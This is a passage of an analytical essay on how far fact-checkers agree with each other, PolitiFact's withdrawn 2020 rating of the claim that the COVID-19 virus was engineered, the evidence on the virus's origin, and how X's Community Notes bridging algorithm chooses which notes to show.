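Lim found that PolitiFact and the Post agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements rated "half true" or "mostly false". Markowitz and colleagues also found that the two organisations agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", while the Post's Pinocchio ratings for "half true" statements looked close to random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received a personal award for donating land.

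Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself. Suppose two fact-checkers independently rate a claim, and each picks the right rating 60% of the time, is one step too harsh 20% of the time and is one step too lenient 20% of the time. On a claim in the middle of the scale, they agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). At the bottom of the scale there is no harsher rating to give, so each picks the bottom rating 80% of the time and they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They would agree more at the ends even if those claims were no easier to judge.

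The claims in the middle are probably harder, though, because their ratings depend on framing. Lim adds that politicians may word claims ambiguously on purpose. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several fact-checkers struggled to explain how they get from the evidence to a verdict, and one mentioned instinct. A Polish fact-checker said everyone on the team has to agree before an article goes out, because they have different points of view. Some organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain, avoid the problem by writing verdicts in sentences instead of choosing from a scale.

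For an AI developer, ratings at the ends of the scale are fairly safe to use as ground truth, at least for claims like those in these studies, but the middle ratings are not. If a model rates a claim "mostly false" and PolitiFact rates it "half true", the model has done no worse than a second fact-checker might. Training it to match PolitiFact exactly would mostly teach it PolitiFact's habits. The developer would do better to train it on what the fact-checkers found, such as the unchanged salaries and the larger office budgets.

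### The dispute over what agreement proves

Uscinski and Butler argue that fact-checkers' methods for selecting statements, weighing evidence and reaching verdicts fall short of scientific standards and threaten to stifle political debate. One of their objections is that fact-checkers rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that they had not backed some of their anecdotes with numbers, and offered the high consistency between fact-checkers as evidence that the method works. Uscinski answered in a rejoinder that shared political bias could explain this consistency just as easily as shared access to the truth.

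In 2015, Morgan Marietta, David Barker and Todd Bowser asked whether a citizen could use fact-checkers to settle three large disputes: whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what consequences the national debt will have. According to Lee and colleagues, the study compared PolitiFact, the Post's Fact Checker and FactCheck.org, and found that they agreed on climate change but disagreed on the debt. Only PolitiFact had examined racism. This fits the idea that fact-checkers agree when they check things that have already happened or can be measured. Claims about the debt's consequences are partly predictions and partly claims about causes, and Uscinski and Butler expect fact-checkers to have trouble with both.

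The pay-raise claim supports their objection to giving one verdict on several facts bundled together, since two careful organisations gave different weight to the claim's true part. Their broader suggestion that political facts are generally too open to interpretation for fact-checking does not fit how well PolitiFact and the Post agree on clear falsehoods.

Uscinski is also right that agreement does not prove accuracy, and Amazeen's lenient way of counting agreement weakens that evidence further. But "just as easily" overstates the case for shared political bias. Bias can affect ratings most where editors have to use their judgement, so a strong shared bias should also make organisations agree in the middle of the scale, but they agree least there. A weaker bias could still make both organisations a little too harsh on one party while their ratings of individual claims differ at random.

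### How to detect a shared bias

No measure of agreement can reveal a bias that the organisations share. If two organisations both rated every Republican claim one step too harshly, they could still agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Markowitz and colleagues tried to address this by looking at Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, when 6 of PolitiFact's 11 relevant statements also appeared among the Post's fact-checks. But this only shows how often the two picked the same statements, and they could choose or rate statements unfairly in the same way under both presidents. Altuncu and colleagues ran a language model over the articles of their 39 organisations and found that more leaned left than right. They warn that the result depends on the model's accuracy. An article's wording is also weak evidence that its verdict is wrong.

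Ratings from people with different politics are more informative. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the 207 articles from their headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small groups balanced by party agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) also compared liberals' and conservatives' ratings with each other and with journalists' ratings.

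These studies make a large bias less likely, but they measure agreement with correlations, which barely change when fact-checkers are consistently harsher on one party. Suppose fair ratings have a standard deviation of two steps, the two parties' claims are equally accurate, and half the claims are Republican. If fact-checkers rate every Republican claim one step too harshly, their ratings will still have a correlation of 0.97 with the fair ones (2/√4.25). A better test would compare the average gap between the crowd's and the fact-checkers' ratings for each party's claims. If fact-checkers were harsher than a balanced crowd on Republican claims but not on Democratic ones, either they or the crowd would be biased, and someone would have to examine the evidence to find out which.

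An experiment could test fact-checkers for a shared bias without relying on the crowd. Researchers could write pairs of claims that contain the same error, such as a governor taking credit for jobs that existed before the election, and make the governor a Republican in one version and a Democrat in the other. Each fact-checker would rate one version, chosen at random. If the average ratings differed by party, the fact-checkers would share a bias, however well they agreed with one another. An AI developer can run this experiment on a chatbot thousands of times at little cost, giving it each version in a separate conversation.

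Even this would test only the verdicts. To find out whether organisations choose claims unfairly, researchers would have to draw a random sample of checkable statements from each party, check them all, and compare the results with what the organisations published.

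## The retracted fact-check on the origin of COVID-19

Fact-checkers who rely on the same experts can share those experts' overconfidence as well as their biases. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its worst rating to the claim that scientists had made the virus that causes COVID-19. Eight months later it withdrew the verdict, although nobody had shown that the claim was true.

### Yan's claim and PolitiFact's verdict

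On 15 September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan, formerly of the University of Hong Kong, appeared on *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, then the most-watched programme on American cable television. Yan called the virus "a man-made virus created in the lab" and accused the Chinese government of releasing it on purpose. Yan and co-authors had alleged "sophisticated laboratory modification" in a paper posted online a day earlier. Two organisations linked to Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, had backed the work.

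The day after the interview, PolitiFact published Daniel Funke's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020), which rated the claim "Pants on Fire" and called it "inaccurate and ridiculous". Its main evidence was a March 2020 paper in which Kristian Andersen and other biologists examined the genome and concluded that the virus was "not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus". Funke wrote that the genetic structure "rules out" manipulation.

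The three health authorities that Funke quoted hedged their statements, but his verdict did not. A spokeswoman for the World Health Organization (WHO) said that all available evidence suggested an animal origin, which she called "probable, likely". Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading voice on COVID-19, said the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, wrote of a "likely" recent emergence from animals.

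Funke also described Yan's political backers and noted that it was unclear whether anyone had peer-reviewed the paper. Those are good reasons not to take Yan's word for the claim, but they show only that Yan had not proved it, whereas PolitiFact had rated it false.

### Four claims about a laboratory

People who say the virus "came from a lab" can mean at least four things, and the evidence available in 2020 was much more relevant to some of them than to others.

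| Claim | Evidence in September 2020 |
|---|---|
| China released the virus deliberately | The US Defense Intelligence Agency saw no credible evidence of this |
| Scientists engineered the virus | Andersen and colleagues found no sign of it in the genome |
| An engineered virus escaped by accident | The same genome evidence counted against this, since it requires engineering |
| A natural virus escaped by accident | The genome could not settle this |

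Yan asserted the first two claims, and PolitiFact rated a sentence that contained only the second. The genome could not settle the fourth because a virus looks the same whether it infects a researcher collecting samples from bats or a market trader. For the same reason, a health authority that says the virus came from animals has not ruled out a laboratory accident.

Funke's article acknowledged that the evidence did not rule out an escape of a virus that Chinese researchers were studying. But the summary at the top told readers that health authorities had repeatedly said the virus "was not derived from a lab", so someone who read only that could easily have thought PolitiFact had rejected all four claims.

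An engineered virus that escaped is one kind of laboratory leak, so it cannot be more likely than a laboratory leak of any kind. New evidence about biosafety in Wuhan might make an accident more likely without making engineering any more likely. People who cite PolitiFact's retraction as proof of a leak therefore confuse the claim that the virus was engineered with the claim that it leaked, as do readers who thought the original verdict had ruled out a leak.

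### The withdrawal

The question quickly became respectable again in May 2021. On 2 May the science writer Nicholas Wade published an 11,000-word article arguing that the evidence favoured a laboratory leak. On 11 May Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, confronted Fauci about American funding for research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. Three days later 18 prominent biologists published a letter in *Science* calling for an investigation of both natural and laboratory origins.

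On 17 May PolitiFact removed Funke's fact-check from its database and kept the full text in an archive. It explained in an editor's note that its sources had included researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that more people now disputed this. It called Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". It cited no new evidence in the note that anyone had engineered the virus.

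PolitiFact published a much longer report on the same day. Kim and Kertscher (2021), in *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus*, separated a leak from engineering and gave the arguments about each. Scientists generally agreed that the genome had no clear signs of tampering, but some argued that skilled engineers might leave none. If so, a clean genome is evidence against engineering without ruling it out. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that the virus was engineered and thinks that half of all engineered viruses would have no visible traces. After finding no traces, they should lower the chance to

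(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.053

The answer would be zero only if engineering always left traces.

There was other evidence against engineering. The closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2, a bat virus that the Wuhan institute had sequenced, shared only 96% of its genome. The virologist Robert Garry said that laboratory work could not close a gap of about 1,200 genetic letters, and that engineers would have needed to start from a virus at least 99% similar. To engineer the virus, the institute would therefore have needed a much closer relative that it never disclosed. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford and one of the 18 signatories, was asked whether such work had produced the virus and answered, "I have no idea. Nor does anyone else."

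A scientist could sign the letter without believing that the virus came from a laboratory. Another signatory, the coronavirus specialist Ralph Baric, told PolitiFact that the virus had passed from bats to humans, though he had said earlier that one could probably not rule out an escape from a laboratory.

PolitiFact was not consistent. In February 2020 it had rated false a website's claim that scientists had engineered the virus in a laboratory, which is practically the same claim as Yan's. On the day of the withdrawal it added a similar note to that article, *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020), but kept the rating because the claim "is unsubstantiated and lacks evidence". The February article mostly argued that there was no evidence for engineering, while Funke argued that the genome ruled it out. That difference explains why PolitiFact thought Funke's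 article had held up less well, but it hardly justifies giving the same claim two different statuses.

PolitiFact's scale is part of the problem because it has no rating for a claim that has little support but might be true. "Half true" is for claims that are partly accurate, which is different from having a 50% chance of being true. Snopes's "unproven" rating would have fitted Yan's claim in both 2020 and 2021.

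### Facebook's removal of posts

In September 2020 Facebook labelled the clip of Yan's interview as false information, and Carlson's programme called this censorship. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*, the company said that leading health organisations, including WHO, had "debunked" the claim.

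Facebook dropped this rule on 26 May 2021, nine days after PolitiFact's withdrawal. The company announced the change in Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a post it revised throughout the pandemic. It cited "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts.

The rule had lasted about three and a half months. It covered only claims that the virus was man-made, so a post saying that a natural virus had escaped by accident should have stayed up, if moderators distinguished the two claims. Removal is also harsher than a label, since users can read a labelled post and judge the label for themselves. A platform should be more certain before it removes a claim than before it labels one, but here it removed a claim based on a consensus that was already starting to weaken.

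### The scientific evidence since then

Most virologists who study the question favour an animal origin, and the evidence for it has grown since 2021. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies that mapped the earliest known cases and found them clustered around the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. Michael Worobey, one of the researchers, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the virus came from a laboratory and the first cluster appeared at the market by coincidence. A 2024 study found genetic material from the virus and from susceptible wild animals in the same part of the market.

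However, nobody has found an infected animal at the market, and an outbreak could have grown there after an infected person walked in. The 1 in 10,000 figure also depends on how well the known cases represent the actual first cases, and China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients that WHO asked for.

Supporters of a laboratory origin rely mainly on circumstantial evidence. The outbreak began far from the bats that carry the virus's known relatives, and near an institute that collected and modified bat coronaviruses. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, told Kim and Kertscher that the institute did some of this work without adequately protecting its staff. People who suspect the virus was engineered also point to its furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect human cells and that researchers have added to other viruses. Andersen replied that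 distantly related coronaviruses have such sites naturally.

WHO itself has softened an earlier verdict. In March 2021 a joint team of Chinese and international experts called a laboratory escape "extremely unlikely", as Kramer (2021), in *Here's what the WHO report found on the origins of COVID-19*, reported. WHO's director-general said on the same day that all hypotheses remained open. A new expert group then spent more than three years on the question. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), it judged four hypotheses separately:

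| Hypothesis | The group's judgement |
|---|---|
| Spillover from animals | Best supported by the available scientific data |
| Accidental laboratory-related event | Neither provable nor excludable without more information |
| Arrival on imported frozen products | No new evidence in favour |
| Deliberate manipulation, then a laboratory breach | No scientific evidence favouring this over natural evolution |

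The group could not assess a laboratory accident because China refused to provide staff health records and biosafety documents from the Wuhan laboratories. It also lacked the data behind the reports of the American and other governments. This answer is more useful than "extremely unlikely" because it lets a reader distinguish a hypothesis with evidence against it from one that nobody has been able to test.

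Politics affected this group too. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and another member resigned two weeks before publication. One listed author objected to evaluating a laboratory incident at all.

### The intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 since 2021, and most of them have had little confidence in their own answers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, first published their differing views in August 2021, in its *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. The later rows come from Klepper (2025), *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, and Rappler's *No direct evidence COVID started in Wuhan lab*.

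| Date | Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural | Low |
| August 2021 | One agency | Laboratory | Moderate |
| August 2021 | Three agencies | Undecided | – |
| 2023 | Energy Department | Laboratory | Low |
| 2023 | FBI | Laboratory | Director said "most likely" |
| June 2023 | CIA and one other agency | Undecided | – |
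| January 2025 | CIA | Laboratory | Low |

The CIA changed its answer after reanalysing only the intelligence it already had. The Biden administration had requested the work, and Trump's new CIA director released it within days of taking office. The agency added that both origins remained plausible. The *Daily Mail* nevertheless ran the headline "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which the fact-checkers at Science Feedback rated misleading. Like PolitiFact, the newspaper had treated an open question as settled, though in favour of a lab origin rather than against it.

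The agencies were less divided on Yan's actual claim. In 2021 they all judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. Most also thought, with low confidence, that it was probably not genetically engineered, while two said there was too little evidence to tell. Although its members were specialists reviewing the evidence with care, WHO's expert group later dropped these qualifications and described the agencies as unanimous that nobody had engineered the virus.

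### The White House and the documents of June 2026

The Trump administration treats a laboratory origin as settled. In 2025 it replaced some government websites about COVID-19 with a page titled *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*. Jay Bhattacharya, who runs the National Institutes of Health, has been less definite. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture*, he told an audience at the agency that the case for a laboratory origin seemed more compelling, but argued that policy should guard against both laboratory and natural outbreaks.

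On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing Director of National Intelligence, released 67 documents under the headline "Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID". Renée DiResta of Georgetown University reviewed them in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026), for the legal and policy magazine *Lawfare*. DiResta accepted that American money had reached coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, which was already public knowledge. But DiResta found no document identifying an American-funded virus that became SARS-CoV-2, and no intelligence assessment concluding that the research had caused the pandemic.

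Gabbard also accused Fauci of manipulating the agencies' assessments. The documents include notes of a June 2021 briefing at which Fauci recommended scientists for the agencies to consult. They also include emails in which officials questioned whether to take such recommendations and decided against using Fauci as an outside reviewer because of an apparent conflict of interest. DiResta harshly criticizes Gabbard, but bases the argument on numbered documents that anyone can check and agrees that a laboratory accident is plausible.

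The index to ODNI's *18 June 2026 Release of COVID-19 Documents* (2026) lists emails from 16 and 18 September 2020, the week of Yan's interview, about the agencies' interest in the "Yan report". It also lists a May 2020 report titled "COVID-19 Lab Modification Conditions Present at WIV" (the Wuhan institute). So government analysts were examining the possibility of engineering while PolitiFact was calling it ridiculous. PolitiFact could not have seen this material, and a title or an expression of interest is not evidence that the claim was right. Still, "ridiculous" seems a strong word for a question that analysts were still studying.

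Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, written for the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, that a retired CIA officer disputes ODNI's claim that it cannot release more records on the origin of COVID-19. The officer says that intelligence reports on the origin remained readable after redaction.

### A verdict that favoured a Democrat

PolitiFact has also been too generous to a Democrat. During the 2008 campaign, Barack Obama said that people who liked their health insurance could keep it under his plan, and PolitiFact rated the statement true. In 2009 and 2012 it rated versions of the promise half true. After insurers cancelled millions of policies that did not meet the new law's requirements, PolitiFact named the promise its Lie of the Year for 2013.

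The ratings of Obama's promise and Yan's claim went wrong for different reasons. In 2008 there was no law to examine, so PolitiFact could check only whether Obama was describing his proposal accurately. Many readers would have taken "true" to mean that they would keep their insurance, which was a prediction, so Uscinski and Butler's objection to rating predictions applies well. Yan's claim was about a past event, but investigators lacked the evidence to establish the origin of the virus.

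Two examples cannot show which party fact-checkers favour, or how often they make such mistakes. Counting corrections would not measure the error rate well either, because an organisation that never admitted an error would have a perfect record. The count would also depend on what qualifies as a correction. PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on Yan, kept its February 2020 verdict on the same claim, and replaced its early view of Obama's promise with later verdicts. Only the first would appear in a list of withdrawals. Outsiders could measure the error rate better by rechecking a random sample of old verdicts, including ones that nobody had complained about.

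### What overconfidence costs

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, puts a number on the cost of overconfidence. If someone gives a claim a probability p, the penalty is (p − 1)² if it turns out to be true and p² if it turns out to be false. Lower is better. When the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

For a past event such as the origin of a virus, the "true chance" means how often claims with equally good evidence turn out to be true. Suppose that chance is 30% and readers take "Pants on Fire" to mean 2%. The expected penalty for that rating is 0.3 × 0.98² + 0.7 × 0.02² = 0.288. The expected penalty for an honest answer of 30% is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

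The result depends heavily on which claim the verdict is about. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2020 the evidence gave a 30% chance that the virus came from a laboratory in any way, and a 3% chance that scientists had engineered it.

| Probability given | Expected penalty, any laboratory origin (30%) | Expected penalty, engineering (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.102 |
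| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On these numbers, "Pants on Fire" was a good answer to the narrow claim that PolitiFact rated, although "rules out" was too strong. Readers got a bad answer when they applied the rating to laboratory origins in general, and would have done better to give that broader claim a 50% probability.

But 50% is not a safe answer for every disputed claim. For the claim that the virus was engineered, it does far worse than 2%. Fauci made a similar point in private pandemic notes that Senator Paul released in 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026), Fauci was "almost certain" of a natural origin but kept an open mind about a leak, and he wrote that two possible explanations need not be equally probable. Fact-checkers who respond to the retraction by calling every disputed claim "unproven" would still be miscalibrated, but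 in a different way.

The virus has a factual origin, but nobody knows it yet, so nobody can judge whether people's answers were right. According to ODNI's 2021 summary, a firmer conclusion could come from learning how the first person caught the virus from an animal, or from finding that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. The dispute has lasted partly because China has withheld evidence that might establish one or the other.

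An AI system trained in 2020 to repeat PolitiFact's verdict would have learned to be too certain. It could instead have answered that Yan had offered no good evidence that the virus was engineered, that most experts thought it came from animals, and that nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident. That answer would not have needed a retraction in May 2021, and it is still accurate in December 2026.

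## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

PolitiFact's staff rated Yan's claim and later withdrew the rating. On X, users write corrections, called notes, and other users rate them. A published algorithm, not an employee, selects which notes everybody sees under a post. X says it shows a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics, so it infers those points of view from the ratings.

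### From a proposed note to a status

Twitter, now X, launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. To join, people must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). Newcomers can only rate notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's final status, lose points when they don't, and may write notes once they have five. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025, but people still do the rating.

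Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Every note starts as "needs more ratings", and only participants can see it then. If its status changes to "currently rated helpful", X shows the note to everyone under the post. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the status changes to "currently rated not helpful", even participants have to take an extra step to read the note. The algorithm runs again as new ratings come in, so a note can lose its status.

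Most notes start undecided and stay that way. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that 10.4% of human-written notes are rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful, which leaves about four in five undecided. These figures exclude undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

### Partisan raters and the original voting rule

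Birdwatch originally used a vote. Twitter showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, whoever the raters were.

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the pilot in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022). They combined Twitter's public data on notes and ratings with the posts, and estimated participants' partisanship using methods from earlier research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact Checking Program Birdwatch*. Participants judged posts by political opponents more negatively and were more likely to call a note unhelpful if an opponent had written it. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary, partisanship often predicted these judgements better than the content did.

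Allen, Martel and Rand had professional fact-checkers look at 57 of the posts that participants had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed about 86% of them, MIT Sloan reported. This is a lenient test, because only one of several fact-checkers had to agree, but it suggests that the opponents' posts that people flagged were often misleading.

Voting on notes makes partisanship a bigger problem, because the side with more raters can get its own notes shown and block the other side's. On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced the vote with a bridging algorithm (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

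### The formula

A team at Twitter published the method in Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), *Birdwatch*. The algorithm tries to predict every rating, with "helpful" counting as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. ("Somewhat helpful", a later addition, counts as 0.5.) The prediction for rater u and note n is

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

| Term | Name | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
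| μ | Global mean | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| i_u | Rater intercept | How much more or less generous this rater is |
| i_n | Note intercept | How much people like this note beyond what the other terms explain |
| f_u × f_n | Rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor | How well the note suits this rater's side |

The viewpoint factors can be positive or negative. The algorithm predicts a higher rating when the rater's factor and the note's factor have the same sign, because their product is positive, and a lower rating when the signs differ. A note with a factor of zero appeals equally to both sides.

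The algorithm starts with small random factors and keeps adjusting all the numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as well as possible. People who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar factors. Which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

A note's status depends on a score called the note intercept. The rater intercepts and viewpoint factors can account for praise from generous raters and political allies, so only the remaining approval raises the note intercept. Wojcik and colleagues classified a note as helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

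### A worked example with four raters

Suppose the global mean is 0.5 and four people have rated a note. Two have a viewpoint factor of −1, two have +1, and all four have a rater intercept of zero. The algorithm must now choose the note's intercept i and factor f so that this total is as small as possible:

Σ(r − 0.5 − i − f_u × f)² + 0.15i² + 0.03f²

The sum runs over the four ratings r and measures how wrong the predictions are. The last two terms are penalties that pull i and f towards zero, a technique called regularisation. It stops the algorithm from reading too much into a handful of ratings. Because the four raters' factors add up to zero, the best values are

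i = Σ(r − 0.5) / (4 + 0.15)

f = Σ(f_u × (r − 0.5)) / (4 + 0.03)

| Who finds the note helpful | Note intercept | Note factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4.15 = 0.48 | (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4.03 = 0 | Shown |
| Only the two at +1 | (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4.15 = 0 | (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4.03 = 0.50 | Not shown |
| Both at +1 and one at −1 | (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4.15 = 0.24 | (0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4.03 = 0.25 | Not shown |

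When only one side likes the note, the viewpoint factor explains the ratings almost perfectly, leaving nothing for the intercept to explain. When three of the four like it, the intercept is well above zero but still too low. With two sides of equal size like these, just over 90% of the ratings would have to be "helpful" for the intercept to reach 0.40.

It is harder for a note to pass when its raters are generous. If all four raters had a rater intercept of 0.2, the algorithm would predict ratings of 0.7 from them. Unanimous approval would then give a note intercept of only (4 × 0.3) / 4.15 = 0.29, and the note would fail.

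Bridging differs most from voting when one side outnumbers the other. Suppose 90 raters at +1 like a note and 10 raters at −1 dislike it. Twitter would have shown the note under the old rule because it has 90% approval, but the bridging algorithm gives it an intercept of practically zero.

These examples hold the mean and the raters' numbers fixed, but the real algorithm estimates them together with the notes' numbers. Four ratings would also be too few, since the 2022 version required at least five, and Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for a helpful note at ten.

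### Why intercepts have the larger penalty

The penalties matter mainly when only one side has rated a note. Suppose all four raters are at +1 and like the note, so each rating is 0.5 above the mean. The algorithm could fit these ratings equally well by giving the note a high intercept (everyone likes it) or a high factor (this side likes it).

The penalties settle the matter. Because the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03), the cheapest solution has a factor five times as large as the intercept:

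| Penalty on intercept | Penalty on factor | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

With the actual penalties, even a thousand people on the same side could not get the note shown, because its intercept would never rise above 0.5 / 6 = 0.083. A note needs approval from people with different viewpoint factors to get a higher intercept. If the penalties were swapped, four people on the same side could get the note shown.

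Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they cared more about keeping bad notes off Twitter than about showing every good one. The algorithm therefore treats praise for a note as partisan until people on the other side also rate it helpful.

### The current threshold and added filters

The threshold is still 0.40, according to the dataset paper *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025). A note must now also meet other conditions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists a minimum for net helpful ratings and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so a strongly one-sided note can fail even if its intercept is high enough.

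The algorithm has also filtered raters since its original version. It calculates provisional note statuses, drops people whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, and recalculates everything. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this filter removed roughly half the raters in Wojcik and colleagues' data. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it can also exclude sincere people who often disagree with the consensus.

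In its technical documentation, Community Notes (2025) describes several more rules:

- Raters can give reasons for their ratings, including that a note is incorrect. If surprisingly many people who would not be expected to choose "incorrect" do so, the note needs a higher score, and the algorithm may block it altogether.
- A note becomes "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side have judged it, neither side's average rating is above 0.4, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less.
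- Every note waits at least 30 minutes before X shows it. The wait can be up to 180 minutes longer if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its helpful status.
- Different versions of the algorithm handle countries where the system is well established, countries where it is new, and particular topics. A final step reconciles their results.

The rule about "incorrect" ratings is the closest the algorithm comes to checking whether a note is true, and it depends on raters noticing errors.

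Because X publishes both the code and the ratings, outsiders can check whether it follows its own rules. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) ran the code and got the same status as X for 99.8% of notes. Andreou and Sirivianos used a simplified version and found that the intercept alone separated helpful from unhelpful notes almost perfectly (0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The viewpoint factor alone did no better than chance (0.44). Nobody could have rerun PolitiFact's decision about Yan this way. Someone who distrusts X's owners can still object to the rule or the raters, but can verify that no editor overrode the result.

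### Whether bridging chooses better notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. They showed some people a potentially misleading post alone and others the same post with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A separate group rated how helpful the notes were.

In the December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw no note, and those who saw notes chosen by the 84% vote were 22% less likely. Republicans found the notes chosen by bridging about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

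But the team had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winner's results were probably somewhat inflated. The April 2022 survey, with 15,935 respondents, is a fairer test because the team had already chosen the algorithm. The reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes helpful. Some of the gap may reflect the sample, which could include notes that scored slightly too low for Twitter to show. In a later experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts, according to Mohammadi and colleagues.

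Bertani and colleagues compared notes from before and after the 2022 switch. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the later notes got a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps after the switch, but they also rated one another more harshly, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues caution that other changes on the platform may have contributed.

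None of these tests checked whether the notes were true. Wojcik and colleagues called a note "objectively informative" if it improved readers' understanding of the post's claims, but they measured whether readers agreed with the post less. A persuasive false note under an accurate post would have scored well on that measure.

### What agreement is evidence of

A note passes only when people who usually rate notes differently have found it helpful. The divide between them is largely political. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), who compared X's viewpoint factors with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the factors matched a left–right scale.

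Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide that a single scale leaves out. It is largely independent of left and right, and they interpret it as trust in institutions. If two conservatives rate a note about vaccines as helpful, and only one of them trusts public health agencies, they have agreed across a real divide. But X's algorithm may give them the same viewpoint factor and so give the note no credit for their agreement.

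The raters are also unrepresentative of the public. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of them supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran the algorithm without some of these people, the selection of notes shown often depended on a few dozen of them.

Agreement across the divide can still be good evidence that a note is true, provided the two sides tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 60% of proposed notes are accurate, and each side independently approves 70% of the accurate ones. A false note usually flatters one side, which approves it 60% of the time, while the other side approves it only 10% of the time. If only the flattered side's opinion counted, 64% of approved notes would be accurate. If both sides had to approve, it would be

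(0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 92%

Now suppose neither side has any reason to question the mistakes in the false notes, so each side approves 60% of them. The share of approved notes that are accurate then falls to 67%, and requiring agreement helps very little.

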